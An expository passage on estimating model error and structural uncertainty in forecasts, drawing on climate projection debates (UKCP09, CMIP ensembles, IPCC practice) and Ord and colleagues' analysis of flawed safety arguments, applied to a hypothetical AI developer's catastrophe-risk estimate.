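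Suppose the analyst adds a discrepancy. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) describes a common choice, a Gaussian process with a mean of zero. This is a probability distribution over curves, in which errors at nearby points are similar and the similarity fades with distance. Let the correlation halve with every 0.2 along the x-axis, and suppose the analyst estimates a standard deviation of 0.11 from the data. With b held at 0.75, the discrepancy at the edge of the data, x = 1, is 0.25. The correlation halves five times between x = 1 and x = 2, so the forecast at x = 2 rises by only 0.25/32, or about 0.008. The analyst now forecasts 1.508 with a standard deviation of 0.11, while the true value is 4.

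The discrepancy term failed because the analyst assumed that errors beyond the data would be about as large as errors within it. For 4 to lie within two standard deviations of the forecast, the analyst would have needed a standard deviation of about 1.25 at x = 2, eleven times the typical error in the data. An analyst who knew that the missing term was some multiple of x² could have fitted y = bx + cx² to the same data and forecast 4 exactly. This knowledge has to come from understanding the system. Li and Xiong report that Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan similarly concluded in 2014 that forecasts beyond the range of the data are reliable only if the forecaster has real information about the discrepancy. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), all methods of calibration (fitting a model's parameters to data) need some assumption about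 the discrepancy's form to estimate the parameters accurately.

### A discrepancy for the developer's figure

The hypothetical developer can add a discrepancy term to its risk estimate of 0.0001. Errors in a product of probabilities multiply, so it makes sense to measure the discrepancy in powers of ten. A discrepancy of 1 means the true risk is ten times the model's estimate, and a discrepancy of −1 means it is a tenth of the estimate. Suppose the analysts give the discrepancy a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, which means they consider the model equally likely to overstate or understate the risk.

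| Standard deviation of the discrepancy | Average probability of catastrophe | Chance that the risk exceeds 0.001 | Expected loss from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Half a power of ten (about threefold) | 0.00019 | 2% | 0.19 |
| One power of ten (tenfold) | 0.0014 | 16% | 1.4 |

The expected loss depends on the average probability, which rises with the spread even though the median stays at 0.0001. In the last row, there is an 84% chance that the risk is below the threshold, but delay is still the better choice because the loss from delay is only 1 unit. Most of the average comes from a 2% chance that the risk is at least 100 times the model's estimate. Delay becomes the better choice when the standard deviation reaches a factor of about 8.5.

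The developer therefore has to justify the spread as well as the figure. Its analysts might test their method on common harms such as fraud, find that their estimates are usually within a factor of three, and use the middle row. But a catastrophe may involve pathways that fraud does not, so the error could be larger, just as the missing curve matters far more at x = 2 than between 0 and 1. The analysts might also move the distribution's centre upwards, since a forgotten pathway can only add to the risk.

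### How UKCP09 estimated its own error

UKCP09, the British government's 2009 climate projections, applied the discrepancy method on a large scale. The projections were meant to help planners in transport, healthcare, water supply and coastal defence adapt to climate change. Frigg and colleagues describe projections on a 25-kilometre grid, fine enough to distinguish London from Oxford, for overlapping 30-year periods up to 2100. Users could look up probabilities for quantities such as the temperature of the warmest summer day. Under a medium-emissions scenario, the central estimate was that summer rainfall in central London would fall by 20 to 30%.

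The projections began with HadCM3, a global climate model from the Met Office, the national weather service. It was too slow for the number of runs required, so the team did most of them with HadSM3, a version whose ocean is 50 metres deep everywhere and has no currents. Experts chose 31 parameters they considered crucial, out of the model's hundreds, and gave a plausible range for each. The team then did 280 runs of HadSM3 with different values of these parameters, and later added 17 runs of HadCM3. A set of runs that changes only the parameters and keeps the equations the same is called a perturbed-parameter ensemble.

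A few hundred runs cover very little of a 31-dimensional parameter space. Trying every combination of just a high and a low value for each parameter would take more than two billion runs. The team therefore built an emulator, a statistical model that estimates what the climate model would produce at untried settings and how uncertain each estimate is.

The team estimated the discrepancy from 12 other climate models. For each one, it used the emulator to find the HadSM3 settings that came closest to that model's output, and recorded the remaining difference. It used these 12 differences to calculate the average and covariances of the discrepancy. The team then gave more weight to parameter settings that matched past observations, allowing for the discrepancy and measurement error, and added the discrepancy again when projecting future climate. Finally, it used a regional model to get from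 HadSM3's grid of about 300 kilometres to the 25-kilometre grid.

### The core assumption

In *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*, Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013) argue that UKCP09 depends on two assumptions, which they call core and proxy. The core assumption is that the climate model is informative, meaning that its discrepancy from the real climate is small, and that this discrepancy is normally distributed.

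Frigg and colleagues dispute the first part, noting that climate models could not reproduce the American Dust Bowl drought of the 1930s even when modellers supplied the observed sea temperatures. In their longer critique, they also cite a test of 53 versions of HadSM3 on 32 climate variables. The versions missed the observations by 5 to 8 standard deviations on average, and by 23 or 24 for some variables.

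These errors are large, but they are the model's errors before anyone adds a discrepancy, which is meant to allow for them. A forecaster could make the discrepancy wide enough for the past observations to be unsurprising. This would also widen the forecast, which may then no longer help a planner choose between two heights of flood barrier. So a small discrepancy seems necessary for the projections to be useful at 25 kilometres, but not for the forecaster to be honest about their uncertainty.

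Frigg and colleagues have a stronger objection, about how the model responds to warming. Climate models differ by up to 3 degrees in their average global temperature for the twentieth century. A model that is 3 degrees too cold will have snow and sea ice in places where the real world has none. As the planet warms, that snow and ice will melt in the model and change how much sunlight the surface reflects, but this change won't happen in the real world. A correction that fits the past climate can therefore be wrong for the future one, just as the correction to the straight line was wrong at x = 2.

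The longer critique accepts the normal distribution for the sake of argument but asks for evidence that it can capture the structural errors. The shape of the distribution matters most for extreme events. A normal distribution gives a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million that a quantity will exceed its average by five standard deviations. A heavier-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) gives about 1 in 600. Twelve differences between models cannot show which distribution is closer to the truth.

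### The proxy assumption

The proxy assumption is that the differences between HadSM3 and the 12 other models are a good guide to the difference between HadSM3 and the real climate. The team justified this by noting that the average of many models matches the present climate better than any single model does, and that there is evidence that the models' errors are partly independent.

Frigg and colleagues reply that the average can be better than the other models and still not be good enough for decisions. An accurate average also does not imply accurate probabilities. On independence, the project's own science report says that some errors are common to all the models, and that its estimate of the discrepancy is therefore probably a lower bound.

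The critics' greater worry is that the whole distribution may be in the wrong place. A lower bound would be manageable if the distribution were only too narrow, because users could widen it. They compare the method to correcting a Newtonian prediction of Mercury's orbit using other Newtonian models, none of which includes the effects of general relativity. The same problem appears in the straight-line example. A second analyst who allows the line to have any intercept would fit y = x − 1/6 to the data and forecast 1.83 at x = 2. That forecast differs from the first analyst's by 0.33, while the first analyst's is 2.5 away from the truth.

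Frigg and colleagues also question how UKCP09 chose its probabilities for the parameters. The UKCP09 team treated the middle 75% of each continuous parameter's range as equally probable and let the probability fall to zero at the ends. But modellers can often describe the same process with either of two parameters. For example, the speed at which ice falls out of a cloud is inversely proportional to the time it stays there. If the speed lies between 0.5 and 2 in some unit, and all speeds in that range are equally probable, the chance that it is below 1 is one in three. If all the corresponding times are equally probable instead, the chance is two in three. The team checked some alternatives, including ranges 15% wider, and found modest effects, but the alternatives were all close to the original choice.

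The emulator is also imperfect, because it treats the model's output as a smooth function of the parameters when the output also depends on the starting conditions. In three runs that differed only in those conditions, two projected a precipitation increase of about 30% over Birmingham and the third just over 10%, even when averaged over 30 years. Even a perfect emulator would predict only what the model would produce if run again, not the real climate.

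### The statisticians' defence

UKCP09's *Climate change projections* (2010) says that discussions with the statistician Jonathan Rougier encouraged the team to adopt the method. Rougier's later papers probably contain the best defence of it, though a qualified one.

The defence starts from Rougier and Goldstein's view that any probability for a unique event, such as a severe drought in England in the 2020s, is a personal judgement. A forecaster who leaves out the discrepancy is judging it to be zero, which is just as subjective as any other value and harder to defend. Rougier and Crucifix (2014), in *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, are scathing about forecasts that begin "assuming that the simulator is correct". They argue that policymakers have to deal with the total uncertainty, and that if climate scientists won't assess the limits of their own model, nobody else can.

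This is a convincing argument for having a discrepancy term, but it is weaker support for the one UKCP09 used. Rougier and Goldstein are "hesitant to endorse" the comparison with other models. They welcome any method that helps climate modellers propose a discrepancy, provided that the results agree with the modellers' own judgements. UKCP09 seems to fail this condition, because its team regarded the discrepancy as a lower bound and so must have believed that the true uncertainty was probably larger than the published one. Rougier and Crucifix suggest asking people who state a probability whether they would bet on it, and by its own account the UKCP09 team would have had reason to refuse some bets at the published odds.

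Rougier and Crucifix want modellers to run a coarser model hundreds of times for each scenario, varying the parameters and also swapping in modules that represent a process in a different way. Swapping modules changes the form of the model, so it can reveal some structural error that varying the parameters alone cannot. They estimate that a minimal study of this kind needs 120,000 simulated years. With the detailed models of the time, one research centre would have taken about a century to finish it.

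The Met Office released UKCP18, the successor to UKCP09, in 2018. It updated the probabilistic projections with newer models and observations, and added a set of individual global simulations, some from variants of the Met Office's own newer model and some from models built elsewhere. A planner can test a reservoir against each simulated future without assigning it a probability. The planner then relies less on the estimated discrepancy, but would still miss an error that all the simulations share.

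### Recent work on calibration

Climate modellers usually allow for structural error when fitting a model's parameters by tolerating a larger mismatch with the observations or by compromising between them. Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* that this can push the parameters towards values that compensate for the error. Their method looks for outputs that the model cannot match at any parameter setting, even after allowing for uncertainty in the emulator and the observations, and leaves those outputs out of the fitting.

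The method was tested on an atmosphere model with 34 varied parameters and an ensemble of 100 runs. Some of the resulting parameter settings had smaller errors than the model's standard settings on several measures. In a controlled experiment, tolerating the structural error did bias the parameters, as feared. The method can detect only errors larger than the uncertainty in the emulator and the observations. It also provides no distribution for the error in outputs it leaves out, so forecasting those outputs still requires a discrepancy term.

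Li and Xiong address forecasts beyond the data. They split the discrepancy into the error that would remain if the parameters had their true physical values and the error that comes from using the wrong values. To tell the two apart, they fix the average of the first error over chosen input ranges, with zero as the default. They prove that the data can determine the parameters under this and some further conditions. They report that their method predicted much better than existing methods how mirrors used in chip-making behave at temperatures far above those in the data.

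The proof does not show that the condition holds for a particular system. For the straight line over the whole range of the data, the default condition requires the average of x² − bx to be zero, which gives b = 2/3 and a prediction of 1.33 at x = 2. This answer is unique but slightly further from the true value of 4 than the ordinary fit. Li and Xiong's condition can improve a forecast when engineers have grounds for it, such as knowing roughly how far their model is off on average.

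## When ensembles and expert judgement justify a distribution

UKCP09 estimated its own error from 12 other climate models, assuming that models differ from each other much as they differ from the world. Forecasters often rely on a simpler version of this assumption when they treat the spread of results from many models as a probability distribution. If 27 of 30 models project warming between 2 and 4 degrees, they give that range a probability of 90%.

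### Models that happen to exist

The best-known collections come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which brings together state-of-the-art climate models from research centres around the world. Nobody chose these models to cover the range of possibilities. Katzav and colleagues call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity", the established term for whatever models are available at the time. Rougier and Crucifix compare it to surveying the next 100 people who pass a particular lamp-post instead of drawing a careful sample of the population.

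Each centre also tries to build the best model it can, so the ensemble is a set of best guesses. If 30 economists each name the most likely inflation rate for next year, their answers may range from 2 to 3% even though they all think 5% is possible. Katzav and colleagues cite evidence that climate models also explore extremes poorly, and that they share biases that make their results cluster in the wrong place.

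Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008), in *Towards the Probabilistic Earth-System Model*, checked an ensemble of 18 models against temperatures from 1971 to 1990. For each place, they found the threshold temperature below which the coldest third of observed seasons fell. In an accurate ensemble, about a third of the simulated seasons would also be colder than this threshold. Allowing for chance, they accepted about 25 to 42%. The ensemble met this standard across only 16% of the globe for June to August and 19% for December to February. In many parts of the northern hemisphere, more than 70% of the simulated seasons were colder than the threshold.

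Palmer and colleagues agree that subtracting a steady bias helps with weather and seasonal forecasts, but they doubt that it is enough for climate change. To show why, they made a distorted copy of a simple chaotic system to serve as the model, and applied the same push to both. Even after they had matched the two averages, the copy responded more weakly than the original and in a different direction.

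Combining models is still useful. In 24 of 180 comparisons of seasonal forecasts, a nine-member ensemble drawn from five models did significantly better than one of the same size from a single model with random variations. It did significantly worse in three.

### What thirty models are worth

Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose there are N models, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of the errors is Nσ² from the models individually plus N(N − 1)rσ² from the pairs. Dividing by N² gives

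variance of the average's error = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.517σ², about what two independent models would give. Adding more models of the same kind would never make the ensemble equivalent to more than two independent models. The table shows how many independent models an ensemble is equivalent to.

| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 30 models | Unlimited models |
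|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Climate models can err together for several reasons. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020) warn in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* that many models share code and that some processes are missing from all of them.

Analysts cannot estimate r from the ensemble alone. Each model's error can be split into a shared part, with variance rσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)σ². The shared part moves every model by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the spread.

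Suppose the developer asks 30 teams to build their own models of its system's risk. Their figures centre on 0.0001, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, or about threefold. As before, the analysts measure errors in powers of ten and assume that they are normally distributed. The standard deviation of the error in the central figure is then

0.5 × √(r/(1 − r) + 1/30).

| Correlation between the teams' errors | Typical error in the central figure | Average probability of catastrophe | Expected loss from release |
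|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 0.0002 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 7.4-fold | 0.00075 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 10-fold | 0.0014 | 1.4 |

Every row describes the same 30 figures. The loss from delay is 1 unit, so the developer should release if the correlation is 0.75 and wait if it is 0.8. The developer can't tell which correlation is right from the figures alone. It would need outcomes to compare them with, or knowledge of how much the teams relied on the same assumptions.

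### Two conditions for a distribution

Katzav and colleagues ask when such results justify a distribution for the real world. Like Frigg and colleagues, they expect forecasters to believe the distribution they give, but sincere belief is not enough, because it may go beyond the evidence. They describe two kinds of support, either of which would be sufficient.

One justification for a distribution is repeated out-of-sample testing. A weather forecaster who often announces a 40% chance of rain can check whether it rains on about 40% of those days, and revise the method if it doesn't. Williamson and colleagues describe how forecasters have improved their hurricane models in roughly this way, by testing them against successive storms and keeping the versions that did better.

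The test needs plenty of outcomes and a system that does not change much over the forecast period. Seasonal forecasts have few outcomes, so forecasters add "hindcasts", which are forecasts of past seasons made afterwards. These are useful but not truly out-of-sample. Projections for the end of the century have very few relevant outcomes, and Katzav and colleagues add that nobody knows how closely the test conditions resemble a warmer world.

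The developer is worse off because it would need about 3,000 system-years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from outcomes alone, that the yearly probability of one is below 0.001. Those years would all have to come from systems that are similar to the new one in the relevant ways.

The other sufficient condition is extremely well-confirmed theory. Astronomers simplify when they predict the motions of planets, but they can use the theory of gravitation to work out how much each simplification matters. Climate scientists know the equations for the flow of air around a sphere, but these have no exact solutions. Models also represent clouds and other small-scale processes poorly, and these processes affect even the largest scales. Theory therefore gives little guidance on which model structures an ensemble should include or what a known bias implies for a projection. Success in reproducing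 the past doesn't provide this guidance either, because rival models with different projections might have reproduced it too.

Katzav and colleagues conclude that weather forecasts meet the first condition and that climate projections meet neither. This may be too sweeping. Shepherd (2021) points out in *Bringing physical reasoning into statistical practice in climate-change science* that averaging over the whole planet tends to reduce the relevant physics to principles of energy and heat, which are part of fundamental theory. Theory therefore supports projections of global temperature much better than projections of regional rainfall. Even for global temperature, theory supports the direction of change better than the amount. Williamson and colleagues note that climate models still differ about threefold in how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

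### With a distribution or without one

Katzav and colleagues set out two positions for cases where neither condition holds. They prefer the first, P1, under which nobody should offer a distribution. They argue that an expert who judges future rainfall in a region relies on models with serious flaws in how they represent clouds, ocean patterns and natural variability. Without theory or tests to show what those flaws imply, the expert doesn't know which other hypotheses would fit the data equally well, and so doesn't know the range of possible futures, let alone how to weight them. To give a single distribution, the expert would have to set its limits somewhere, knowing that the choice was partly arbitrary.

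Katzav and colleagues consider the reply that experts know more than the models' output shows, because modellers learn which assumptions matter by adjusting their models, and because several lines of evidence may agree. They accept that this helps but deny that it is enough, since those lines of evidence may rest on shared hypotheses that nobody has compared with the alternatives. Under P1, scientists would still describe the futures that deserve to be taken seriously, using methods such as possibility theory that do not need a single distribution.

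Under the second position, P2, experts offer the best distribution they can, but they must state that it is unreliable to an unquantified extent and that they are giving no guidance on what to suppose if it is misleading. A merely plausible distribution does not count as "best" because it ignores other plausible ones, and a consensus distribution does not count because it leaves out the views that came second. The experts should reflect the diversity of the field, so a panel on sea level made up only of ocean specialists, with nobody who studies ice sheets, would not qualify. If the experts use an ensemble, they should prefer one built to be as varied as possible and say how they think it relates to the real world.

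The way the experts combine their estimates can determine whether the developer releases. Suppose nine of ten experts put the yearly risk at 0.0001 and the tenth puts it at 0.02. The median is 0.0001, which favours release. The average is 0.0021, which gives release an expected loss of 2.1 units and favours delay. Katzav and colleagues say that which information to leave out arguably depends on what the users need, and so on their values. They set aside the question of who counts as an expert, though they consider it of primary importance. In this example, leaving the tenth person off the panel would lower the average to 0.0001, and the developer would release.

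P2 also leaves the board with a practical problem. The board can enter 0.0001 into the cost-loss rule, but not a warning that the number is unreliable to an unknown extent. For the warning to affect the decision, somebody has to judge how unreliable the number might be.

### How the IPCC adjusts its models' ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, made judgements of this kind in its Fifth Assessment in 2013. It took the range that contained 90% of the CMIP results for temperature and judged that the real outcome was only "likely" to fall inside it, which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a probability of 66% or more. Hawkins's *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5* shows that, for the next few decades, the report likewise gave 90% ranges from models alongside an overall range that it labelled "likely".

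This adjustment raises the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to as much as 34%. If the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the range, the chance of warming above it rises from 5% to as much as 17%. A planner who would build a higher sea wall at a 10% chance of such warming might therefore build it with the adjustment but not without it. Under the formula for shared error, a 90% range from 30 models with normally distributed errors has a 66% chance of containing the truth if the correlation between the errors is about 0.75.

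Katzav and colleagues report that researchers who study the effects of climate change often leave out this adjustment. These researchers typically choose a high, a medium and a low model run, so they never examine the outcomes that the IPCC thought might lie outside the range of the runs.

The Sixth Assessment, in 2021, had a different problem because some of the new generation of models, CMIP6, warmed much more than earlier ones. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), 18% of the CMIP6 models had a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide) above 5 degrees. Several studies found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly. The usual practice of weighting every model equally, or "model democracy", would have raised the projected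 warming simply because several centres had built hot models.

Lee, Marotzke and colleagues describe the solution in *Future Global Climate*, the report's chapter on projections. They averaged the results of three published methods that adjust the models' projections using observed warming. They also ran a simple energy-balance model, set to match a separate assessment of climate sensitivity with a central value of 3 degrees and a 90% range of 2 to 5. The final projection weights these two sources equally. In a high-emissions scenario, it puts the warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 at 2.4 to 4.8 degrees, with a probability of at least 90%. Carbon Brief reports that, across the scenarios, the projected warming by 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7 degrees lower than the plain average of the models.

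In 2013 the IPCC expressed less confidence in its projections than the models' spread implied, and in 2021 it made them cooler and narrower than that spread. Both times the reasons came from outside the ensemble. The 2021 method has more evidence behind it, but it isn't an out-of-sample test, because the projection used the observed warming. A hot model may also correctly represent something that the past record doesn't reveal. Lee, Marotzke and colleagues write that warming above the assessed range is extremely unlikely but that they cannot rule it out. *Climate simulations*, a 2022 comment in *Nature*, urges other researchers to follow the IPCC in weighting models by how well they reproduce other evidence. Carbon Brief would keep the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes, and Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) similarly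 describes them as useful for exploring what would happen if sensitivity were very high.

Williamson and colleagues review a way to learn from an ensemble without treating its spread as a probability. Researchers look for a quantity that can be observed today and that correlates, across the models, with a future quantity. For example, models in which snow retreats strongly each spring, exposing darker ground, also show strong retreat under long-term warming. Satellite measurements of the spring retreat therefore suggest which models are more accurate about the long-term retreat. The relationship held in three generations of models, but if every model leaves out the same process, it may still fail in the real world.

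Katzav and colleagues think the IPCC's practice moves towards P2 but stops short of it. The IPCC's reports aim for consensus and do not openly state that their distributions are unreliable to an unquantified extent. They attach labels such as "medium confidence", but Katzav and colleagues think these wrongly suggest that somebody can measure how much confidence a distribution deserves.

### The case for stating a probability anyway

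Rougier and Crucifix, like Rougier and Goldstein, start from the view that a probability is a personal judgement. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.2 would pay up to 20p for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Scientists who talk about "the uncertainty" of future climate, as if it were a quantity like the strength of an ocean current, commit what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy. Shepherd likewise treats the probability of a claim about climate change as a degree of belief, since there is only one Earth.

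The probability should then account for model error, as in the argument for a discrepancy term. Flaws in the models are a reason to change the probability, and it is hard to see how they could be so severe that the expert has no view at all.

Rougier and Crucifix also imagine a risk manager who must choose a policy and defend it to an auditor, and who worries about the height of the Thames Estuary in 2100. On her own, she might guess that the water will be no lower than today and at most two metres higher. She consults an expert because his judgement is better informed than hers. If he refuses to give a probability, which the auditor could at least question, she still has to decide how high to build, and her choice will depend on a guess that nobody has written down or examined.

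For the same reason, they want a named person to own each judgement. They call IPCC reports valuable but argue that nobody owns the judgements in them, so an expert who merely repeats those judgements has nothing at stake. They criticize the uncertainty guidance given to the Fifth Assessment's authors for never defining "probability", which leaves policymakers unsure whether different scientists mean the same thing by it.

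Their defence does not assume that the numbers are exact. Following the statistician L. J. Savage, they distinguish the small world in which people calculate from the grand world in which people choose. Calculations in the small world should inform judgements about the grand one without replacing them. This is a good answer to the complaint that a distribution's limits are partly arbitrary, because it treats the distribution as a simplified model of someone's opinion.

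Katzav and colleagues would reply that some opinions do not take this form. A scientist may be sure that one model simulates rainfall better than another, yet have no definite degree of confidence that either is good. Or two sound theories of the Pacific Ocean may give very different probabilities for its state at the end of the year. A forecaster could average the two, but the result would look the same as a probability on which both theories agreed. This objection shows that a single probability can hide information, but not that a decision maker would be better off without the number, provided the expert also reports the disagreement behind it.

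Rougier and Crucifix acknowledge a weakness in the Bayesian approach. An honest expert may give an interval too wide to help a risk manager choose between policies, and the manager may then prefer a rival whose narrower interval looks like superior expertise. An AI developer that selects its own experts has the same incentive, since an estimate of 0.0001 allows a release and one of 0.01 does not. Somebody other than the developer, such as the auditor Rougier and Crucifix imagine, therefore needs to check how it chose the experts and what they disagreed about.

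### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

The dispute is about whether an expert can allow for dangers that nobody has described. Katzav and colleagues note that the set of recognized possibilities changes over time. Scientists now discuss extreme rises in sea level that they might not have considered in the past, and in 2016 results from simple models suggested that Antarctica alone might add more than a metre to sea level by 2100.

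Rougier and Crucifix favour having a group of experts spend several days questioning each other's assumptions with the help of a trained facilitator. In an example they imagine, the discussion ends with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 2.75 metres for the rise in the Thames Estuary. This is wider than the interval one expert began with, because the discussion brought up uncertainties that the expert had overlooked. Such a discussion can't bring up uncertainties that all the experts have overlooked.

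An expert can still account for pathways to catastrophe that nobody has listed by giving a probability to "something else". Suppose the expert gives a 10% chance that such a pathway exists and, if it does, a 1% chance that it causes catastrophe during the year. That adds 0.001 to the original figure, raising the total to 0.0011. The expected loss from release is then 1.1 units, so the developer should wait.

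The difficulty appears when new evidence arrives. Shepherd explains that to update a probability by Bayes' theorem one must know how probable the evidence would be under the alternatives, which in practice means listing all the plausible ones. Suppose the developer runs a limited trial and sees no sign of trouble, as it would expect if its list of pathways were complete. Let c be the probability of such a clean trial if an unlisted pathway exists. The probability that one exists is then

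0.1c / (0.1c + 0.9).

If c is 0.1, the probability falls to about 0.011 and the total risk to 0.00021, so the developer should release. If c is 1, meaning the trial could never have revealed the pathway, the probability stays at 0.1 and the developer should wait. The expert has to choose c without knowing what the pathway is.

A track record could guide the expert's judgement. If investigators had found unlisted pathways in 5 of 50 comparable systems, and trials had given warning of 4 of those 5, the expert would have some basis for the 10% and for setting c at 0.2. The total risk would then be about 0.0003. But this record is an out-of-sample test, applied to lists of hazards instead of forecasts, so a supporter of P1 could accept much of it. It would still give no evidence about the 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe unless some of the unlisted pathways had led to one.

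P1 seems right that, without such a record, the expert's number has little evidence behind it, and a reader mainly learns from it how cautious the expert is. But a developer that releases without giving a number is still judging that the unlisted pathways add less than 0.0009 to the risk. The developer should therefore put the allowance for unlisted pathways on a separate line in the safety case, with the name of the person who chose it and their reasons. A regulator who disagrees could then replace that number and recalculate the total.

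## The chance that the safety argument itself is unsound

The developer's figure could be wrong because of an unlisted pathway, but its analysts may also have relied on a false theory or made a spreadsheet error. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) proposes a way to allow for all of these at once. It considers a hypothetical report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability given that the report's argument is sound, which means that its theory, model and calculations are all good enough for the conclusion. A reader deciding what to do needs the probability of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

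### From the report's figure to the reader's

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The vertical bar means "given", so P(X | A) is the report's figure. The argument is either sound or unsound, and adding the two cases gives

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Ord and colleagues suppose that the one-in-a-billion argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a probability of just 1 in 1,000 even if it were flawed. Multiplying these gives one in a million. Adding the report's one in a billion barely changes this, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. The total would still be about one in a million if the report had given a figure of one in a trillion or called the catastrophe impossible.

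Suppose a reviewer gives the developer's argument a 5% chance of being unsound and thinks that the yearly probability of catastrophe would then be 0.01. The total is

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000595,

or about 0.0006. Release has an expected loss of 0.6 units against 1 for delay, so the developer should still release. If the reviewer instead puts P(X | not A) at 0.05, the total is about 0.0026 and the developer should wait. The choice flips at about 0.018. The table gives the tipping point for other levels of doubt.

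| Chance that the argument is unsound | Probability of catastrophe, if it is unsound, at which release and delay tie |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.090 |
| 5% | 0.018 |
| 20% | 0.0046 |

The discrepancy term also allowed for model error, but it needed a full distribution for the size of that error, while here the reviewer needs only two numbers. The drawback is that P(X | not A) is an average over very different flaws, from one that makes the argument overstate the risk to one that makes it miss a near-certain disaster. This probability also covers unlisted pathways, so a developer that has already added an allowance for them should not count them again.

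### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually divide their doubts into parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because it leaves out failures of the background theory and plain mistakes in the calculations. They split the soundness of an argument into three parts:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

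The last factor is unconditional because they assume that an arithmetic mistake is equally likely whether or not the theory is right. Like Parker, they require only that theories and models be adequate for the purpose. The developer's theory might include the assumption that an AI system behaves in use as it does in tests, and the developer's model is the three-step pathway. If the reviewer gives the theory and the model each a 98% chance of being adequate, and the calculations a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has a 95% chance of being sound.

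Each part has failed in practice. Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats its interior. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15. The designers understood the theory well and knew the stakes were high, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

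To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. Journals had retracted only about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but one statistical analysis suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the times they give a drug. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful than that and suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

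None of these figures measures how often safety arguments fail badly enough to change a decision. A rounding error in the developer's 0.0001 would not matter, while a serious flaw may never lead to a retraction because nobody notices it. The evidence makes it very hard to believe that any long argument has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, which is all the example of the imagined report requires. But the developer needs to know whether the chance is nearer 0.1% or 5%, and the evidence is not enough to determine that.

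### The collider arguments

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which physicists at CERN were about to switch on in 2008. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would consume the Earth, or a hypothetical substance called strange matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

Physicists had already faced the second fear over an earlier American collider, the RHIC. A 1999 paper put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation, based on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars we can see. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the paper's upper bound on the yearly risk.

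The argument had a gap. In 2005, after the RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe a planet that had not survived. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk from accelerators was less than 1 in a trillion per year. Experts had missed the flaw, but correcting it did not overturn their conclusion. Cases like this are a reason to keep P(X | not A) well below 1, since many unsound arguments have true conclusions.

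Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk from a flawed safety argument would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then the chance that the argument is flawed, P(not A), multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, P(X | not A), must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could assume a value that low without a substantial argument, so the safety report should not be the final word on the LHC's safety.

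*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published a probability of disaster, although CERN's Michelangelo Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. At that size the first term of the formula is negligible, and almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, which reported on the same conference, Ord's estimate was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The LHC has since run without a catastrophe, but this is little evidence against his estimate, because that outcome was almost certain even at a risk of 1 in 10,000.

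### The worst case

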